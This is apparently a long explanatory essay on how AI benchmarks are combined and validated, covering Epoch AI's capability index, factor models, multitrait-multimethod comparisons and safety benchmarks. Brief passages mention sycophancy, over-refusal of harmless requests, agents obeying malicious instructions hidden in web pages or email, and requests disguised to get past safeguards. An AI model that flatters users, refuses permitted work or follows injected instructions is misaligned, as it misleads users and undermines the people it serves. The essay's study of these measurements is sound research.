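Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the other results from outside sources, which often used different prompts or supporting software for different models. If a model had several results on a benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They left out systems tuned heavily for one benchmark and models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

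A computer then starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every $\alpha$ at 1. It adjusts them to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The sum includes only scores that exist, so empty cells don't need to be filled in. The method does depend on models like Y, which link one benchmark to another. When Ho and colleagues also included models with fewer scores, most estimates hardly changed, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected.

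The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving every $\alpha$. Ho and colleagues removed this freedom by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 1. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that these two models get 130 and 150, which makes one of the original units worth about 24 points. (Whether the units mean anything is a separate question.)

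Epoch AI's December 2025 table of index values gives no margin of error for the two models whose values are fixed by definition. The intervals for other models widen as their scores get further from those two. GPT-5.1 had a value of 150.3, with an interval from 148.8 to 152.0. The original GPT-4 had a value of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, so the scores are not precise enough to show whether it was less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to check how up to date published studies of AI are. It found that the median study tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, a gap smaller than the uncertainty about many older models.

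Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering a model's capability from 4 to 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty reduces its score by about one percentage point, whereas a one-unit change across the middle of the curve changes it by about 24 points. Very low scores therefore give little information about how hard a benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

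They also checked whether companies had inflated the index by training for particular benchmarks or by publishing only flattering results. They estimated capabilities from the benchmarks on which leading developers report scores, then again from the rest. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher on average. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so they found no clear sign of inflation, though the check could easily have missed a small amount.

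#### Agreement with other rankings

The index agrees well with some measures that other people built. The research organisation METR estimates models' *time horizons*, which are based on how long people take to do the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with a capability index based on a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the two indices correlate at 0.95.

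These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in capability. Almost any sensible test would rank GPT-5 above GPT-3.5, and pairs like that raise the correlation. The most capable models are harder to rank, since Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another. Even with an overall correlation of 0.95, tests could still disagree considerably about the order of those ten.

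### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

Ho and colleagues calculate the index from average scores rather than answers to individual questions, because many benchmarks publish only averages. Every question within a benchmark therefore counts the same, although a benchmark's own influence depends on its difficulty and discrimination. As a result, they point out, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered any question differently.

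Average accuracy and IRT assume different theories of what capability is, as Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. Reporting average accuracy relies on classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Capability is then the average score a model would get on questions like those in the benchmark. In IRT, capability is an unobserved quantity that makes correct answers more or less likely, and some answers are better evidence about it than others.

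Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0. The first two separate strong models from weak ones sharply ($\alpha = 2$), and the last two barely do ($\alpha = 0.5$). One model answers only the first two correctly, and another only the last two. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the capability value that makes each model's answers most likely is about 0.9 for the first model and about −0.9 for the second. If all four questions had the same $\alpha$, the two models would get the same estimate, because only the number of correct answers would matter.

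A model can also be equally accurate on two tests but receive different ability estimates. Jo and Wilson gave eight sets of tasks to seven open-source language models. One of the Qwen models was as accurate at recognising sarcasm as at picking out words that belong to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm, where the questions were easier. Ranking the models by accuracy and by estimated ability gave mostly the same order.

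Average accuracy is the better choice if a company wants to know what share of its customers' questions a model will answer correctly and has a representative sample of those questions. IRT is more useful for comparing models that took tests of different difficulty. But it gives more weight to questions on which success correlates strongly with success on the rest of the test, and those may not be the important ones. A question about a rare but dangerous drug interaction might have a low $\alpha$ simply because few other questions resemble it.

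In their basic form, both theories also treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but not for AI systems, whose answers shift systematically with the wording of a question. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people often write the questions, so averaging over questions may not remove the effect of wording.

### What a good fit shows

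Suppose model Z from the earlier table now takes the easy benchmark and scores 90% instead of the predicted 98%. With $\alpha$ at 1 for both benchmarks, no set of capabilities and difficulties can reproduce all five scores. If the researcher lets the hard benchmark have its own $\alpha$, a perfect fit is possible again with that $\alpha$ at about 9.7, but Z's lead over Y falls from 2 units to 0.2. Both this fit and the earlier one are perfect because each has as many adjustable values as scores.

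*In-sample fit* is how well a statistical model reproduces the data used to estimate it. Adding adjustable values to the model can only improve this fit, even if they capture nothing but chance patterns in the data. Researchers therefore also test *held-out prediction*, in which they hide some of the data, estimate the model from the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden part.

The index has 253 adjustable values for its 1,324 scores, so a good fit is not guaranteed. Ho and colleagues split the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The predictions explained 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Some of this accuracy comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks rather than differences in capability between AI models. A fairer test is how much variation the index explains within each benchmark. This averaged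 71% for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but it was calculated on the same scores used to fit the index.

One number per model is a useful summary, but some of the remaining errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

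Good predictions do not show that the S-shaped curve is the right shape either. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and its cross-validated predictions explained 87% of the variation, slightly more than the curve's did.

#### Six possible structures

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested several assumptions about what underlies a set of scores. The study used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks. It applied *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which researchers decide in advance which abilities affect performance on which questions. Each set of assumptions implies a pattern of correlations between questions, which researchers can compare with the actual pattern.

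The table gives two results for each structure, RMSEA and AUC. RMSEA measures in-sample error. Lower is better, and values up to 0.06 are conventionally considered excellent. AUC is calculated on held-out answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

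| Assumed structure | In-sample error (RMSEA) | Held-out prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated ones (*bifactor*) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

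The structure in the last row has the lowest in-sample error but ranks second to last at predicting hidden answers. A researcher who looked only at in-sample fit would have chosen it.

Held-out prediction alone isn't enough to choose between structures. A structure with six unrelated abilities predicts as well as the bifactor structure, even though only the bifactor structure includes a general ability. This is probably because a model's answer to one question can be predicted from its other answers on the same benchmark. The two structures imply different correlations between results on different benchmarks, and the one with six unrelated abilities fits the observed correlations worst. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because it did well on both measures and was simple enough to interpret.

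They also shuffled the questions at random among the six benchmarks and refitted the structures. The more flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark labels correspond to distinct abilities. Under every structure, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the assumed abilities could explain. Bifactor models of human test results are known to exaggerate general factors, and nobody has checked whether they do the same for language models. Hardy and colleagues write that choosing among such models "is not ontology", meaning that the abilities in the best-fitting structure need not exist.

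The choice matters most for the top-ranked models. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability, after adjusting for factors such as who submitted them and how they were trained. Their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of theirs.

#### How many factors

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how many abilities underlie benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, reviews two earlier attempts. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models on 34 tasks, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the fit was poor by the usual standards. Ilić and Gignac started with abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence,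 the network Freiesleben uses as an example. They could not get an acceptable fit for 591 models, so they settled on two factors, a general one and a second that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

That failure is a reason to doubt that the human network transfers to language models, but it is not decisive. Ilić and Gignac had to match existing leaderboard tasks to the abilities by their descriptions, and the tasks may have measured those abilities poorly.

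Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of questions that were difficult for earlier models. To choose the number of factors, Kearns compared the correlations with those in random tables of the same size and kept only factors stronger than chance would produce, which left five. This number evidently depends on which tasks and models are in the table, and a researcher who adds ten programming benchmarks may well find a programming factor.

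### Capability or size

Kearns is mainly concerned that a general factor may only be a stand-in for size, the number of adjustable values in a model's network, because larger models tend to do better on every benchmark. The factor models that psychologists use for people do not include such a variable.

Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, whereas most of the benchmark-specific factors had almost no relation to it. The exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, which still rose with size after they accounted for the general factor.

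Computer scientists have approached the same tables from the other direction, with *scaling laws*, which predict performance from size or the amount of computation used in training. Ruan and colleagues combined the two ideas. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation, and treated the first three sums as a model's capabilities $s$. They then assumed that

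$$s \approx t \log(\text{computation}) + v, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot s + a)$$

where $t$ and $v$ are the same for all models in a family, such as Llama 3.1, and $\beta$ and $a$ belong to the task.

Kearns objects that this leaves no room for measurement error. In matrix form, a factor model is

$$B = LF + E$$

where $B$ is the table of scores, $L$ contains the loadings, $F$ contains the models' capabilities and $E$ contains errors peculiar to each task. Principal component analysis amounts to setting $E$ to zero. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format that trips up some models, the analysis treats the lost points as a lack of capability.

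Kearns's *structured capabilities model* keeps the error term and adds the AI model's size. Each capability has a part that depends on the logarithm of size and a part that size doesn't explain. The capabilities produce the scores, with some error. Before fitting, Kearns corrects each score for guessing and converts it to log-odds, which straightens the S-shaped curve.

#### Against the factor model

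An ordinary factor model of the raw scores had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between AI models on this factor. The structured model had no dominant factor, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

Kearns's own results give reason to doubt this. A factor model with straightened scores but no information about size produced nearly the same factors, at 41% and 37%. So the change of curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Size still explained 38% of the differences on the first new factor and 55% on the second. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the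 tendency for scores to rise together must have another source.

A general factor can depend on model size and still measure something other than size. Children's vocabulary grows with age, but a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary. To show that the factor measures only size, researchers would need to find that models of the same size hardly differ on it, or that those differences predict nothing.

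The fit statistics are mixed. For the straightened scores, adding size made the in-sample error slightly worse, with RMSEA going from 0.062 to 0.068. It improved the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2d - 2\ln \hat\ell$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable values, $\hat\ell$ is how probable the fitted model makes the data, and lower is better. The AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This means that knowing a model's size helps to account for its scores by more than enough to justify the extra values. It doesn't tell us whether the factors are capabilities.

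#### Against scaling laws

Kearns then compared how well the methods predict scores. For each of the 19 groups of tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining group to estimate how they depended on those capabilities, and tried to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
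| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups. A fair coin flipped 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time, and Kearns's test found no significant difference between the two methods' average errors (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the averages comes from one group of tasks, which involved working out when events happened and which both methods predicted badly. Without that group, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns may still be right that a measurement-error term helps, but 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from one collection are too few to show it. The structured model's advantage over size alone is much clearer, because it had a lower error on all 19 groups.

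## Whether tests of one property agree and tests of different properties differ

A statistical model can predict benchmark scores well even if nobody knows whether its factors represent reasoning, model size or skill at multiple-choice questions. Researchers can learn more about what the factors represent by comparing tests. Two tests of the same property should rank language models in much the same order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these *convergent validity* and *discriminant validity*.

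### Properties and formats in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a property with a method of measuring it. A model's score on a multiple-choice reasoning test depends on how well it reasons, but also on how good it is at choosing from a list. If the scores correlate with those on a multiple-choice knowledge test, that may be because reasoning and knowledge are correlated or only because both tests are multiple choice. To separate these explanations, a researcher must measure at least two properties with each of at least two methods. The correlations between these tests form a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. In this invented example, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

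| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written answers | Knowledge, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, written answers | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The bold cells compare tests of the same property in different formats, so they should be the highest in the table apart from the reliabilities. They must be well above zero to show convergence, and higher than the two cells of 0.20, which compare tests that share neither property nor format. Ideally they are also higher than 0.40 and 0.35, which compare different properties in the same format. The bold cells meet all these conditions. With three or more properties, a researcher can also check that the pattern of correlations among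 the properties is the same in each format.

The table also shows a *method effect*, which is the part of a correlation that comes from the tests sharing a format. Reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.40 when both tests are multiple choice, but at only 0.20 when the formats differ. A researcher who had only the two multiple-choice tests could not tell how much of the 0.40 came from the shared format.

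Real tests often do much worse. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a 1934 study in which schoolchildren's classmates rated them on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78, while the correlation between the two measures of the same trait was never above 0.16. Classmates had probably formed one overall opinion of each child and used it to rate every trait.

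A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of a different property. Three parts of a social intelligence test from the 1930s correlated with one another at about 0.28 on average, but at about 0.36 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate property.

Campbell and Fiske thought that agreement between two clearly different methods was enough to show convergence. Discrimination is never complete, because a researcher can only show that a test differs from the tests it was compared with. What counts as a method depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of a personality questionnaire, but a researcher studying how readily a model agrees with users may want to measure that tendency. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater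 but Keeping the Baby*, therefore recommend examining properties and methods in the same way, without assuming that methods contribute only error.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

Random error lowers the correlation between two tests, so an unreliable test will seem to agree poorly with everything. The standard *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be without this error:

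$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If the tests correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is $0.45/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.69.

Correcting correlations for the unreliability of the tests can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two short reasoning tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 correlate at 0.50, while a long reasoning test and a long knowledge test, both with reliabilities of 0.9, correlate at 0.60. Before correction, reasoning tests seem to agree more with knowledge tests than with each other. After correction, the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.91, and the reasoning and knowledge tests correlate at 0.67.

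The correction for attenuation assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, and it depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If both reliabilities were estimated at 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.45 would be corrected to 1.13, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also does not remove method effects. A model that is good at multiple choice scores higher on every run of a multiple-choice test, so this advantage counts as reliable rather than as random error. Marsh and colleagues remove random error by fitting a latent variable to several questions for each combination of property and method, then test statistically whether the correlations that should be higher are.

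### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and compared agreement within groups with agreement between groups, because a complete table would require benchmarks for every property in every format, and nobody has built them all.

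To assign a concept to each benchmark, the researchers took a short phrase from the paper that introduced it. If HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks, had put the benchmark in a category, they used that category. Otherwise, they grouped similar phrases themselves. For example, they put a benchmark of "content safety" and one of "safety discrimination capabilities" under safety detection. This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour).

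Some of these groups contain only loosely related tests, partly because many benchmark papers do not define what they measure. For example, "unsafe behaviour" includes a quiz on knowledge useful for building weapons and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on those two tests would probably not agree.

Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis, leaving 48. On four, the best model was ahead of the median model by less than 5% of the possible range, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than in HELM, mostly because of the form of the answers. The instructions for one benchmark, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

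#### Agreement within and between concepts

Researchers correlated the models' rankings on each pair of benchmarks. Correlations between capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept were, on average, 0.29 higher than those between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

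The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but only summarization was distinct from the other concepts. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether they measured the same concept or different ones. For example, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark rank models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks do.

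A second analysis used answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right or wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and predicted them from the rest with one-parameter IRT models, in which questions differ only in difficulty. They did this once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. The table shows how much using separate abilities improved AUC, the previous section's measure of held-out prediction. A gain near zero means that a single ability predicts the hidden answers about as well as two.

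| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming that two benchmarks measure separate abilities helped slightly less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. The data again give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as distinct.

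The results do not seem to depend on old or weak models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones.

### When the format matters more than the concept

In these data, the closest equivalent to Campbell and Fiske's table comes from bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately. If "gender bias" is a stable property of a model, its gender scores on different benchmarks should agree. However, a model's score here depends mostly on which benchmark is used. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far better than gender scores, or race scores, from different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72.

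They also compared how sharing a format and sharing a concept relate to the correlations between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers that another language model judges. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with an AI judge and the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

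This is weaker evidence of a method effect than it looks, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. Comparing formats is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal benchmarks with the others. Shared format could predict similar rankings better than shared property does simply because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks produce similar rankings, which would happen if both depended on general ability. The one refusal benchmark without an AI judge is some evidence for a format effect. It is multiple-choice, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal benchmarks. Separating the effects of format and property would require writing the same refusal and reasoning questions in both formats.

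### Safety scores that track capability

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tests models with questions about short passages describing people from different groups. In one passage, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at noticing when a passage leaves out the information needed to answer.

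Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Of the bias results in their set of benchmarks, BBQ accuracy was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could improve that score by making its model better at reading, without making it any less biased.

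In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks. The score was the weighted sum of the benchmark results that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks, which were scored so that higher meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
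|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top three safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

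Whether a measure of calibration differs from a measure of accuracy can depend on the scoring formula alone. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Two common measures of calibration are the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error. Across models answering MMLU questions, the calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.201, but the Brier score correlated with it at 0.955, so comparing models by Brier score would mostly mean comparing their accuracy.

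If a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a higher score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety, since a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. The benchmark may still measure something besides capability, just as a benchmark that correlates with model size may measure something besides size. A weak correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark of pure noise would also correlate weakly with capability.

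Desai and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with others of the same concept to check whether they agree, which a comparison with capability benchmarks cannot show. They found that bias benchmarks often disagree with one another. Their results support the earlier finding more modestly. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but only by 0.04 on average.

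Desai and colleagues also found a link between accuracy on BBQ and reasoning. Some BBQ passages supply the answer and others leave it open. In the earlier study, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for passages that supply the answer and −0.37 for those that don't. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds, so the passages that supply the answer may account for much of the link.

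### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch this, and a model does well on them by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks behave much as their designers intended. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench was much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 134 models. The refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with a hard version of OR-Bench.

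Unlike no correlation, a strong negative correlation can be evidence that two tests measure the same property in opposite directions. A thermometer marked backwards would correlate at −1 with an ordinary one, and both would measure temperature. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* groups all three benchmarks under a single factor, strictness of refusal, which the over-refusal benchmark measures in reverse.

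The large gain from separate abilities in the earlier table does not rule out a single tendency that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, because a single ability in the IRT model can only make good results more likely on both. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capability. Reversing the over-refusal scores would show how much of the 0.062 gain remains.

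A correlation of −0.7 accounts for about half of the variation, so even if strictness explains most of the pattern, some models do better on over-refusal than others that are equally strict. Part of that difference is probably skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what a developer would most like to measure. The over-refusal score also stops a model from looking safe merely because it refuses everything.

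### What weak agreement can mean

Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for why two tests of one property might disagree: neither test measures the property, only one of them does, or the property is not a single thing. The correlation between the tests does not, by itself, show which explanation is correct.

"Safety" seems to be one name for several properties. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. The benchmarks covered different risks, including carrying out harmful tasks for a user and obeying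 malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, and a model can resist one of these but be vulnerable to the other.

If the property has several parts, tests of the same part should still agree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found roughly this pattern in eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%. Strictness of refusal had almost no correlation (0.01) with the factor behind the benchmarks TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.

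Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the kind of agreement between quite different methods that Campbell and Fiske asked for. AgentHarm scores how much of a multi-step harmful task an agent carries out, and StrongREJECT, as they used it, tests a model's replies to forbidden requests disguised to get past its safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

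When few models are tested, measures can agree or disagree by chance. In a first test of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a measure of how well models recognise harmless behaviour, which suggested that models that avoid harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

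Some measures have parts that do not need to correlate. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up points for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. These signs can vary separately because the score summarizes the baby's condition, and no one assumes that a single hidden property produces all five. Desai and colleagues suggest that some safety concepts may be similar. A company might reasonably combine scores for protecting private data and refusing to help with weapons, even if the two were unrelated.

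Calling a measure a composite is too easy a defence if researchers do it only after their tests have disagreed. They should say beforehand which parts belong in the measure and why each has the weight it does. Two tests meant to measure the same part should still agree.

### What strong agreement can hide

Tests may also fail to separate reasoning from knowledge because general ability masks a real difference between them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. If that factor alone explained the correlations between benchmarks, any two would correlate at about 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76) or more, whatever they were meant to test.

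A researcher can estimate how far tests $x$ and $y$ agree among models of equal general ability $g$ by calculating a *partial correlation*:

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80, a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.74, and every test correlates at 0.85 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the partial correlations are 0.28 for the two reasoning tests and 0.06 for the reasoning and knowledge tests. Reasoning then looks distinct from knowledge, although the original correlations were nearly the same. But with 53 models, the uncertainty in each original correlation is about as large as the gap between them, so a study could easily miss the distinction or find one that doesn't exist.

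Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, and they suggest that future studies remove the main component that the benchmarks share. Removing it could create artificial differences between benchmarks. If a researcher subtracts the main shared component from two positively correlated tests, the remainders will correlate at exactly −1, regardless of what the tests measure. The effect is weaker with 48 benchmarks but does not disappear. The bifactor structure from the previous section also separates general from specific abilities, but it requires assuming that they are unrelated, which Hardy and colleagues consider unlikely for people.

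It is safer to measure general ability with tests that are not part of the comparison. Wang and colleagues calculated a knowledge score from MMLU and GPQA, then checked whether agent-safety scores were related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks. The knowledge score correlated with task success at 0.60. After adjusting for it, they found no detectable relation between any safety score and task success. This result is consistent with the safety scores measuring something other than competence, but with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more.

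## Explaining and predicting performance on new tasks

Agreement between tests is evidence about questions that models have already answered, but people who use a model usually also want to know how it will do on other questions and why it fails on some of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 79.8% of the questions correctly on the AIME mathematics exam. This score is a *summary* of its results, and it gives no reason to expect more success on an easy question than on a very hard one. A *prediction* would estimate the model's chance of success on each question, including questions it has not yet been asked. An *explanation* would identify what makes the model fail, so that changing that factor would change the result.

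A feature can predict performance without affecting it. If models fail more often on long questions because those questions involve more steps, length predicts failure, but cutting words without removing steps won't make models fail less often.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that they think can both explain and predict a model's performance. ADeLe rates how much of each ability a question requires, then estimates how much of each ability a model has.

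### Rating what a question requires

The method uses 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating a question. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover knowledge of broad fields. The other two cover sources of difficulty that are not abilities. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and *volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A 19th feature, *unguessability*, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

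Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. A question is meant to be at level $l$ if a random group of $10^l$ people has about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. This means roughly 30% of people can answer a level 1 question, 3% a level 2 question and 0.003% a level 5 question. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to improve on them by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

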